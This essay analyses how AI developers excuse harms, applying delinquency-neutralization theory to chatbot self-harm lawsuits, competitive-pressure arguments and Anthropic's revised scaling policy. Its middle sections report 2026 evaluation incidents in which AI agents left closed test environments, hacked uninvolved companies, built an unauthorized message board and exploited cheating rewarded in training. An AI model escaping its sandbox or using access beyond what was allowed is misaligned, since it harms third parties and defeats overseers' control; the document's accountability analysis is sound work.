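OpenAI's case is stronger than the headlines suggested. A chatbot with a very large number of users will talk to many people who are already in danger, and no safeguard will protect all of them. Refusing to talk could leave an isolated person with nobody. If Adam's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and if he tried to get around safeguards that repeatedly directed him to help, a better design might not have saved him.

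Four questions help an overseer test a claim like this:

- Could the developer have foreseen the use?
- Who could have prevented the harm at the least cost?
- What did the developer know at the time?
- Did the developer profit from the conduct it now forbids?

OpenAI's terms of use ban seeking self-harm advice, which weakens its plea of "unforeseeable use", because a company that bans a use has foreseen it. Under product law, manufacturers are generally expected to guard against misuse they can predict.

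Foreseeability is harder to judge in another case. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could foresee that some users would be violent, but whether it could have foreseen this attack depends largely on what the gunman typed.

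A distressed 16-year-old is poorly placed to prevent his own death, and his parents can act only on what they know. The developer sees the messages. Its costs are not trivial, though, because most alarms would be false. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves real danger, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations it would raise 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones:

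share of alarms that are real = 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

At that rate, a developer has a fair argument against calling the police at every alarm, but a much weaker one against less drastic responses, such as ending the conversation or asking a trained person to review it. An account with hundreds of flagged messages is also far more likely to belong to someone in danger than an account with one.

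OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is evidence about what the company knew, and both sides can use it. It suggests that the safeguards often worked, but also that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. An overseer should ask whether any employee ever saw the warnings, since a company can have a flag on record that nobody there has read. One hundred is about 27% of the 377 flagged messages, but the two counts come from opposing sides and may not measure the same thing.

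OpenAI's self-harm rule was a real safeguard if the company had regularly warned or suspended users who broke it, but served mainly as an excuse if the company first invoked it against Adam in court. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI's models flattered users and mimicked emotion to build dependency. Internal figures on whether long emotional conversations kept customers subscribing could support or undermine that allegation.

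Based on what is public, the terms-of-use argument is a weak moral defence, whatever its strength as a contractual one. The argument about causation is unresolved because it depends on transcripts that the two sides interpret in opposite ways.

### When the user or contractor really is to blame

Suppose a skilled fraudster steals a customer's access key and defeats several safeguards that the developer had tested against such attacks. The developer notices within a day, closes the account and has earned nothing from it. If the developer then says "a criminal misused our model", that is a fair account, and an overseer who classified it as a denial of responsibility should still accept it.

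A developer can fairly blame a contractor if it put the requirement in writing and checked that the contractor met it, and the contractor then changed or hid something. Blaming the contractor is less fair if neither side checked. Suppose each would notice an unsafe setting nine times in ten when checking for it. If both check independently, they both miss it 1% of the time. If each assumes the other is checking, neither checks and the setting goes unnoticed. Each can then truthfully say that the other could have prevented the harm, but the contractor's share of the blame does not reduce the developer's.

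### AI agents that entered outside systems

In 2026 that situation seems to have arisen at several companies. Developers test how well their models can hack by having them find a piece of secret information on a machine inside a closed environment. In some of these tests, AI agents, which are models that act through software tools without step-by-step direction, reached the internet and entered the systems of uninvolved companies. The norm at issue was the developers' own rule that the agents had to stay inside the closed environment.

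OpenAI disclosed the first case on July 21, after the AI platform Hugging Face had reported an intrusion. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and that it had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Five weeks later, a longer account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said that the incident "should never have occurred". It called the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developer intended, and listed over-persistence among the causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board they had built. OpenAI also admitted that an internal team had seen early signs in late May, and that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a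 day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did have access "due to a misunderstanding" with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). It also said that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

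In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment. After further tests and the discovery of a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still held that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with its partner on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes" (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google had not announced the incidents before The Wall Street Journal asked about them.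 It said that no disclosure was necessary because the model did no damage and stopped when it discovered the mistake (Senjo, 2026, *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*). It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws.

Google's best argument is that the outcome was mild. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini apparently retrieved no information, and Irregular has said it fixed the known problems on its side. But the comparison to bug bounties fails because companies that offer them invite people to test their systems. Gemini was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one.

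The overseer can sort these explanations into three codes. In a denial, the company says the event didn't happen or that it played no part. In a partial acknowledgment, the company admits the event happened but plays down the harm, the rule or its own role. In a full acknowledgment, the company admits the event happened and says what it did wrong.

| Statement | Main explanation | Code |
|---|---|---|
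| OpenAI, July 21 | Models too focused on a test, with safeguards reduced on purpose | Partial |
| OpenAI, August 26 | Misaligned models, missing safeguards and missed warnings | Full |
| Anthropic, July 30 | Misconfiguration more than misalignment | Partial |
| Anthropic, September | Misaligned behaviour, made possible by misconfiguration | Full |
| Google, September 18 | No damage, and the partner has changed its tests | Partial |

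Sabin also mentions a similar breach involving Meta's model in an Irregular test. An overseer should leave Meta out of the table until it has Meta's own explanation, and should not assume that Meta would give the same account of the shared cause as Irregular.

Both companies were publishing early and said they were still investigating, so the two July codes are not evidence of bad faith. Anthropic's July post came close to full acknowledgment, since it listed checks the company itself could have made.

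ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* interprets the companies' late-August reports less favorably, as putting much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and impossible tasks. Parts of the reports do this, but OpenAI presented the missing safeguards and the slow response as its own failures, as the code requires.

A company that fully acknowledges one incident may not fully acknowledge the next. In September researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed this because the misbehaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents. This is a partial acknowledgment, because OpenAI admitted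 the edits and the lack of a standard but treated its silence as reasonable.

### "The model did it"

Whether a model really was a cause is a factual question, even though a developer that blames its model may seem to be acting like Sykes and Matza's delinquents, who blamed bad companions. The companies ran experiments that help answer that question.

Anthropic's researchers reran the models from points within the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Researchers can test directly how a model responds to different evidence, whereas an overseer can usually only ask a company what evidence would have reversed its decision.

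The experiments suggest that the models and the test conditions both mattered. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models in the same setting. OpenAI kept the test the same but changed the conditions, and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

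The two causes multiply. Suppose one test environment in 100 has an open path to the internet by mistake, and use Anthropic's simulated rates for what a model does when it finds one:

- Original model: 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8% of tests lead to an attack
- Better-behaved model: 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%
- Original model with ten times fewer open paths: 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.08%

An attack requires both factors, so "the model did it" and "the configuration did it" can both be accurate. A company misleads only if it presents one as the full explanation. The simulated rates are rough estimates because a model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently outside one.

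A developer that names its model as a cause denies responsibility when it treats the model as an outsider. A delinquent who blames bad companions didn't raise them, but the developer trained its model, chose the task and decided which safeguards to switch off. OpenAI's August report acknowledges the company's own role, saying that training rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to behave as it did in July.

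Misconfiguration is usually the more comfortable explanation because it is easy to fix, a contractor shares the blame, and it casts no doubt on the product. By retracting it, Anthropic gave up a convenient explanation, which counts in favour of risk reasoning. This evidence is weaker, though, because Anthropic had agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate, and METR might have reached the same conclusion.

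Blaming the model can also make the developer look good. In its July post, OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models. When a company calls its model dangerously capable, an overseer should check whether the company also says what it did wrong in handling the model.

### The defence of legality

Some companies reply that no law forbade the act, without disputing the facts. This defence of legality was the most common justification among the extractive companies that Maher and colleagues studied.

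OpenAI's main legal argument in the ChatGPT cases is that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules for defective products don't apply. Courts have split on similar questions. According to the National Law Review, a California court dismissed a design claim in 2023 because it found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court that year examined each disputed feature separately. If the judge agrees with OpenAI, the families' strict product liability claims could fail, but the ruling wouldn't settle whether the company could have prevented a death.

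The argument about the agent incidents is that AI law does not cover testing at all. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers in Europe argue that a research exemption places such tests outside the EU's AI Act.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption makes sense because a developer has to find out what a model can do before choosing safeguards, and a law that punished dangerous results in the laboratory would discourage companies from looking for them.

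The same article excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. A company can answer that it never meant to test in the real world, and lawyers may argue for years over whether an accident counts as such testing. The exemption also fits some of the models in the Hugging Face incident better than others. OpenAI described only one of them as pre-release, and said that agents running another, GPT-5.6 Sol, had copied private data.

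Even when a company is right that its conduct was legal, the overseer has a broader question to answer. The companies had said that their test environments were closed, and that remains their own standard whether or not a statute requires it. Other laws may also cover conduct that an AI statute omits. Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A company's statements about its safeguards may be regulated even where the test itself is not. California's AI safety law prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about whether they comply with it, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

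## Judging the argument that rivals would do it anyway

A developer that can't blame a user, a contractor or its own model can still say that its competitors left it no choice. In AI, this defence of necessity is more respectable than most excuses because the danger depends on what several companies do, and one that holds back alone may achieve nothing. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

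The argument has four premises, although companies often state only that rivals will act:

- Rivals will act whatever we do.
- Our restraint would not slow them down.
- The outcome is safer if we take part.
- No lesser step would do.

### What evidence each premise needs

A developer that claims rivals will act should name a rival, a product and a date. If the rival is four months behind, releasing now adds four months of harm even if the rival later releases the same thing. The overseer can ask what the developer knew about the rival's plans when it decided to release, and how often its earlier forecasts of rivals' releases came true.

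To show that restraint would not slow rivals, a developer needs evidence of how they responded to restraint in the past. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices to avoid losing recruits, and he calls such effects very strong. If rivals copy its safeguards, they might also copy a pause. Anthropic could answer that rivals copy measures that require little sacrifice, and a pause requires a lot.

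Events in 2026 suggest that rivals will not always press ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) recounts that when Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. However, an accident forced OpenAI's pause, and agreeing with an essay commits a company to nothing, so neither event shows that a rival would match a voluntary pause.

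A developer that says its presence makes the outcome safer has to show that its product replaces a more dangerous one, or that its presence brings other safety benefits, such as research that rivals use. It should also count any harm it does by speeding rivals up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices.

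The best evidence for the claim that no lesser step would be enough is a record, made before the decision, that compares alternatives such as a delay of a few weeks or a release to vetted customers only.

### What the arithmetic requires

Suppose our release would do 10 units of harm. A rival's would do 12, and there is a 90% chance that the rival goes ahead. The expected harm from the rival is then 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Our release doesn't cancel the rival's, so comparing 10 with 10.8 doesn't show that our release is the safer option.

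If we hold back: 10.8

If we release and the rival's harm stays the same: 10 + 10.8 = 20.8

Let d be the share of the rival's expected harm that our release displaces, meaning that it prevents that harm by taking the rival's place. Releasing breaks even when:

10 + (1 − d) × 10.8 = 10.8

d = 10 / 10.8 ≈ 0.93

Unless it has other safety benefits, our release lowers total harm only if it displaces at least 93% of the rival's. If it displaces half, total harm is 15.4 units, and other safety benefits would have to prevent 4.6 units for the release to break even. The existence of rivals is therefore not enough to support the argument, which depends on displacement or added safety benefits.

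A careful developer could win most of a careless rival's customers without preventing much of the harm done with the rival's model. People who want to misuse a model look for the one with the weakest safeguards, so nearly all of them might stay with the rival.

Changing the other premises also changes the result. If our restraint lowered the chance of the rival's release from 90% to 80%, the expected harm from holding back would be 9.6. Our release alone does 10, so it would be worse than holding back even if it displaced the rival completely. A limited release can also do less harm than either a full release or holding back. Suppose the rival's chance of release is still 90%, and releasing only to vetted customers does 2 units of harm and displaces 30% of the rival's. The total is 2 + 0.7 × 10.8 ≈ 9.6, compared with 10.8 from holding back.

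The argument is most persuasive in a race whose winner displaces everyone else. RogerDearnaley makes this case in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If powerful AI had an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic built it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else did, stopping alone would be a bad bet.

If Anthropic would win half the time, joining the race raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70%. But if an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance by ten percentage points whoever wins, it falls back to 60% and joining gains nothing. The overseer therefore needs evidence about how the company's participation affects the race, as well as about who is more careful.

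### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first safety framework of its kind and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic would have to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

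The promise always had an exception for competitors, in a footnote. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in the second version, from October 2024. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

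Anthropic's promise to pause reads as unconditional in the main text, but a footnote makes it conditional. An overseer should record both the footnote and the impression Anthropic gave. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the pause commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, which had been one of Anthropic's own future commitments.

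In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals on which it would grade itself. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that the main change is the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

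An appendix on competitors gives the details:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it can.
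- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In version 3.1, dated April 2, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and called the revision mostly a clarification. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 changed the rules on oversight and the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

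Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 8, 2026) redefined "highly capable" so that a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it sees the pace of AI progress double, or expects it to, plausibly because of automated research. The company has kept the three commitments about competitors but has not restored the original promise to pause.

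### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each company acting alone produces a result that none of them wants. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its claim about rivals was therefore a forecast, which an overseer can compare with what rivals later do.

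Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The US government had shifted its attention from AI safety to competitiveness. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for the most advanced models. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

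It makes sense not to promise an impossible safeguard. But the old policy called for a pause when safeguards were missing, and a company can pause even when it can't build the safeguard. Anthropic therefore needed the argument about rivals to justify dropping the pause.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put that argument more strongly in a TIME interview that Futurism quotes, saying that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". By the arithmetic above, that is true only if Anthropic's models displace nearly all of the harm that rivals' models would do, or bring large safety benefits. The announcement contains no estimate of either.

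The policy does require more evidence when Anthropic relies on this argument for a particular model. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic proceeds partly because its own share is small, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of proceeding and Anthropic's efforts to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. These are good requirements, but they don't explicitly include an estimate of displacement or a list of the lesser steps Anthropic considered.

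### Defenders and critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. One quoted an earlier text on such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same text said that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

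Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would mean falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

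They also list serious costs. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because a risk report admitting high risk won't attract as much scrutiny as a broken promise would. And a company that blames a lack of coordination should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than Anthropic did at the time. In November Amodei published an early outline of possible federal legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, which partly answers that criticism.

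Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, went further and said the policy had always been empty. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. That was a fair question, since critics' claims of foresight need dated records as much as companies' claims do.

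### The six tests applied to version 3.0

Anthropic's revision of its policy was not yet a neutralization, because Anthropic changed a rule without releasing a model that broke it. But it didn't reject the rule either, since it still recommends stronger safeguards for everyone while exempting itself until others adopt them. If Anthropic uses that exemption to defend releasing a model that the old policy would have held back, the defence will be very close to a neutralization.

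An overseer can still test whether the argument about rivals drove the decision to drop the promise. These are my scores, based on public evidence:

| Test | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded before the decision? | The exception for competitors dates from 2023, and Anthropic broadened it in October 2024 | −1 |
| What would have reversed it? | Anthropic set conditions for future delays, but didn't say what would have made it keep the promise | 0 |
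| One standard for all findings? | Anthropic says rivals copied its policy but expects them not to copy a pause, and the difference in cost may explain this | 0 |
| Same reason for every audience? | The policy, announcement and interview broadly agree, but all are public | 0 |
| Does each defence give up the last? | Anthropic offered its reasons together | 0 |
| Did the reason ever cost anything? | By February 2026 the situation Anthropic feared had not arisen | 0 |

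The early record gets only one point because it shows that the reason was available but doesn't show that anyone weighed it in 2026. Starting from even odds, a total of −1 would mean a 33% probability of rationalization. But the result is "unresolved" because only one test had a nonzero score.

Internal papers could settle the question, most usefully by showing whether Anthropic's leaders would have kept the promise if they had expected rivals to match a pause, and whether one of their own models was about to reach a threshold. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because the required safeguards, or a pause, would have been very costly. That supports Anthropic's case for reform, but it also confirms that the company had a commercial motive to drop the promise.

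### The training delay of November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down on its own. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

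Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

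Both descriptions can be correct, because Amodei was describing how far the delay set Anthropic back in the race, and Lifland was describing its effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland's figure also leaves out much of the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic used the six weeks to halve the chance of someone stealing its next model, the delay would be worth a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later. The overseer should therefore ask what Anthropic's security and alignment staff achieved by January.

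Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research to improve later models. Lifland estimates that continuing this wait while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

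In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

### Are the two decisions consistent?

In February Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, and in November it delayed training alone. The delay doesn't contradict the argument outright, because Anthropic had refused to promise a pause but hadn't ruled one out. Version 3.1, published almost eight months before the announcement, said that Anthropic might pause even when its commitments didn't require it. A six-week delay also risks much less of a company's lead than the open-ended pause in the old policy.

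Circumstances had changed too. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei gave two reasons for the new view: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. This explanation is reasonable, and Amodei gave it more than two months before Anthropic announced the delay.

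But the delay does undermine the broader form of the February argument. If Anthropic can wait six weeks to improve its security without giving up the race, competition doesn't make all unilateral restraint pointless. The next time Anthropic says that competition forced it to proceed, the overseer can ask why it couldn't wait another six weeks.

The delay is only modest evidence that Anthropic means what it says about risk. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. This probably slowed its work on new models. But its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as much of a sacrifice. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round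 of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A training schedule from before the decision, showing a November start, would rule that out.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI has had its own exception since April 2025. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI would first:

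- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

On paper, this exception is stricter than Anthropic's of October 2024, because OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold. An overseer can also check whether OpenAI kept its promise to acknowledge the change. If OpenAI weakens a safeguard without announcing it and later blames a rival, it has failed one of its own conditions.

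The condition about overall risk comes closest to the arithmetic above, since a rival's release justifies OpenAI's only if OpenAI adds little to the total. But "meaningfully" is vague. Suppose the rival's system does 12 units of harm and OpenAI's weaker safeguards would add 2. OpenAI would have to decide whether a 17% increase is meaningful, and a company under pressure will answer that kind of question in its own favour. OpenAI could prevent this by setting a limit on the increase before any rival's release.

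Google DeepMind and Meta wrote related ideas into their frameworks in early 2025. Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a rival's earlier release could put Meta's model below the threshold. Both provisions are vaguer than OpenAI's clause. Companies revise these documents often, so the overseer of any of these companies, including xAI, needs the version in force on the day of the decision.

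Companies could invoke all such clauses against each other. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards because of a rival, the rival can cite OpenAI to justify weakening its own. The overseer should find out which company weakened its safeguards first and check whether it had any reason besides its expectations about the others.

### "Industry standard"

A developer may also say that its decision was normal for the industry, typically with a claim such as "Our testing was in line with industry standards." Unlike the defence of necessity, this denial of deviance doesn't require the developer to have had no alternative.

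The overseer should first ask how many comparable developers did the same thing when releasing comparable models. The developer may be pointing to a custom even though it has agreed to a written standard. If its own framework promises completed outside tests, it has already accepted a stricter standard than the custom, so the number of developers who did the same doesn't support its argument.

Common practice can also change when the risk hasn't. Suppose three of five laboratories wait for outside testers before each release, and then one of them stops. The other two can now truthfully say that most laboratories don't wait, and use this as a reason to stop as well. Williams and Freund have a similar worry about version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may treat its retreat as permission to weaken theirs.

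American courts have long been wary of this defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radio receivers, even though few tug companies supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

But industry practice is sometimes good evidence. If every laboratory, even the most cautious, has dropped a test because it never found anything, a newcomer has a fair reason to skip it. The overseer can check whether the developer also follows the industry when others are stricter. Anthropic's commitment to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, where the cost is similar, is valuable for this reason.

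A company can also treat a problem it shares with others as a reason to accept more responsibility. In September, Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He concluded that every frontier company should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, rather than that such incidents were normal.

### Promises to stop if others do

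If a company goes ahead with a deployment only because its rivals would, it should be willing to promise to stop when they stop. A company that uses its rivals as an excuse has more to lose from such a promise, because it would have to stop even though it still had other reasons to continue.

The promise is good evidence of sincerity only if the company might have to keep it. Suppose 80% of sincere companies would sign a promise with a realistic condition that outsiders can check, but only 20% of insincere ones would. Signing then multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by four. If the condition will almost certainly never occur, perhaps 70% of insincere companies would sign too, and signing would multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

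Anthropic's appendix on competitors contains promises of this kind, and they are more specific than most. But the promise to match careful rivals applies only if all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong measures, the chance that all five would have them is 0.8^5 ≈ 33%. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure. A promise to match the safety measures of, for example, the three largest competitors, with an outside body deciding whether they qualify, would be much harder to avoid.

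Amodei made a different promise in the November essay. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This condition depends entirely on the company's own beliefs. To make it testable, Anthropic would have to say in advance which experimental results would change its mind.

Two companies that each sincerely promise to stop once the other has stopped can both keep their word forever without either stopping. To pause, they need a common starting date and someone to confirm that both have kept to it. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown that would include the leading laboratories and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But Anthropic gave few specifics, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the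 magazine he doubted the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

Anthropic's September plan was more concrete. The company committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but made limits on the pace of AI progress conditional on coordination among companies and governments. Admitting evaluators makes the commitment to those limits more credible, because evaluators inside each company could confirm whether it had slowed down. Amodei also noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, so a company may be sincere even if it has made no agreement with its rivals.

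Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company that wants others to believe its argument about rivals could publish a draft of the agreement it would sign, stating how long the pause would last, which companies would have to join, and what evidence it would accept that they had stopped. If those companies offered to sign and the company refused, that would be strong evidence that rivals were never the real obstacle.

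## Judging appeals to a larger purpose

In an appeal to higher loyalties, a developer can admit that a release broke a rule and may do harm, but still say that something more important was at stake. Such appeals are hard to judge because the purpose is often good and the developer often believes in it.

### Loyalty to a gang and loyalty to humanity

The teenagers Sykes and Matza described were loyal to a small group. AI developers usually appeal to humanity, patients or the nation, so it isn't obvious that they are using the same technique.

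One view is that appeals to a larger purpose count as appeals to higher loyalties, because that technique lets one accepted duty override another, whatever the size of the group. Sykes and Matza's slogan for it, "I didn't do it for myself", would fit in a product launch announcement. Companies also have a motive to pick wide purposes. Schoultz and Flyghed point out that profit is the most obvious higher loyalty for a business but a poor defence against a charge of serious human rights abuse, so companies speak of economic development and democracy instead.

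The other view is that weighing a rule against a larger good is ordinary moral reasoning. Sykes and Matza themselves note that many people who otherwise respect private property think it right to take and share out scarce goods when need is acute. If a half-tested model could help doctors in an epidemic, most people would want its developer to weigh the lives at stake against its promise to finish the tests.

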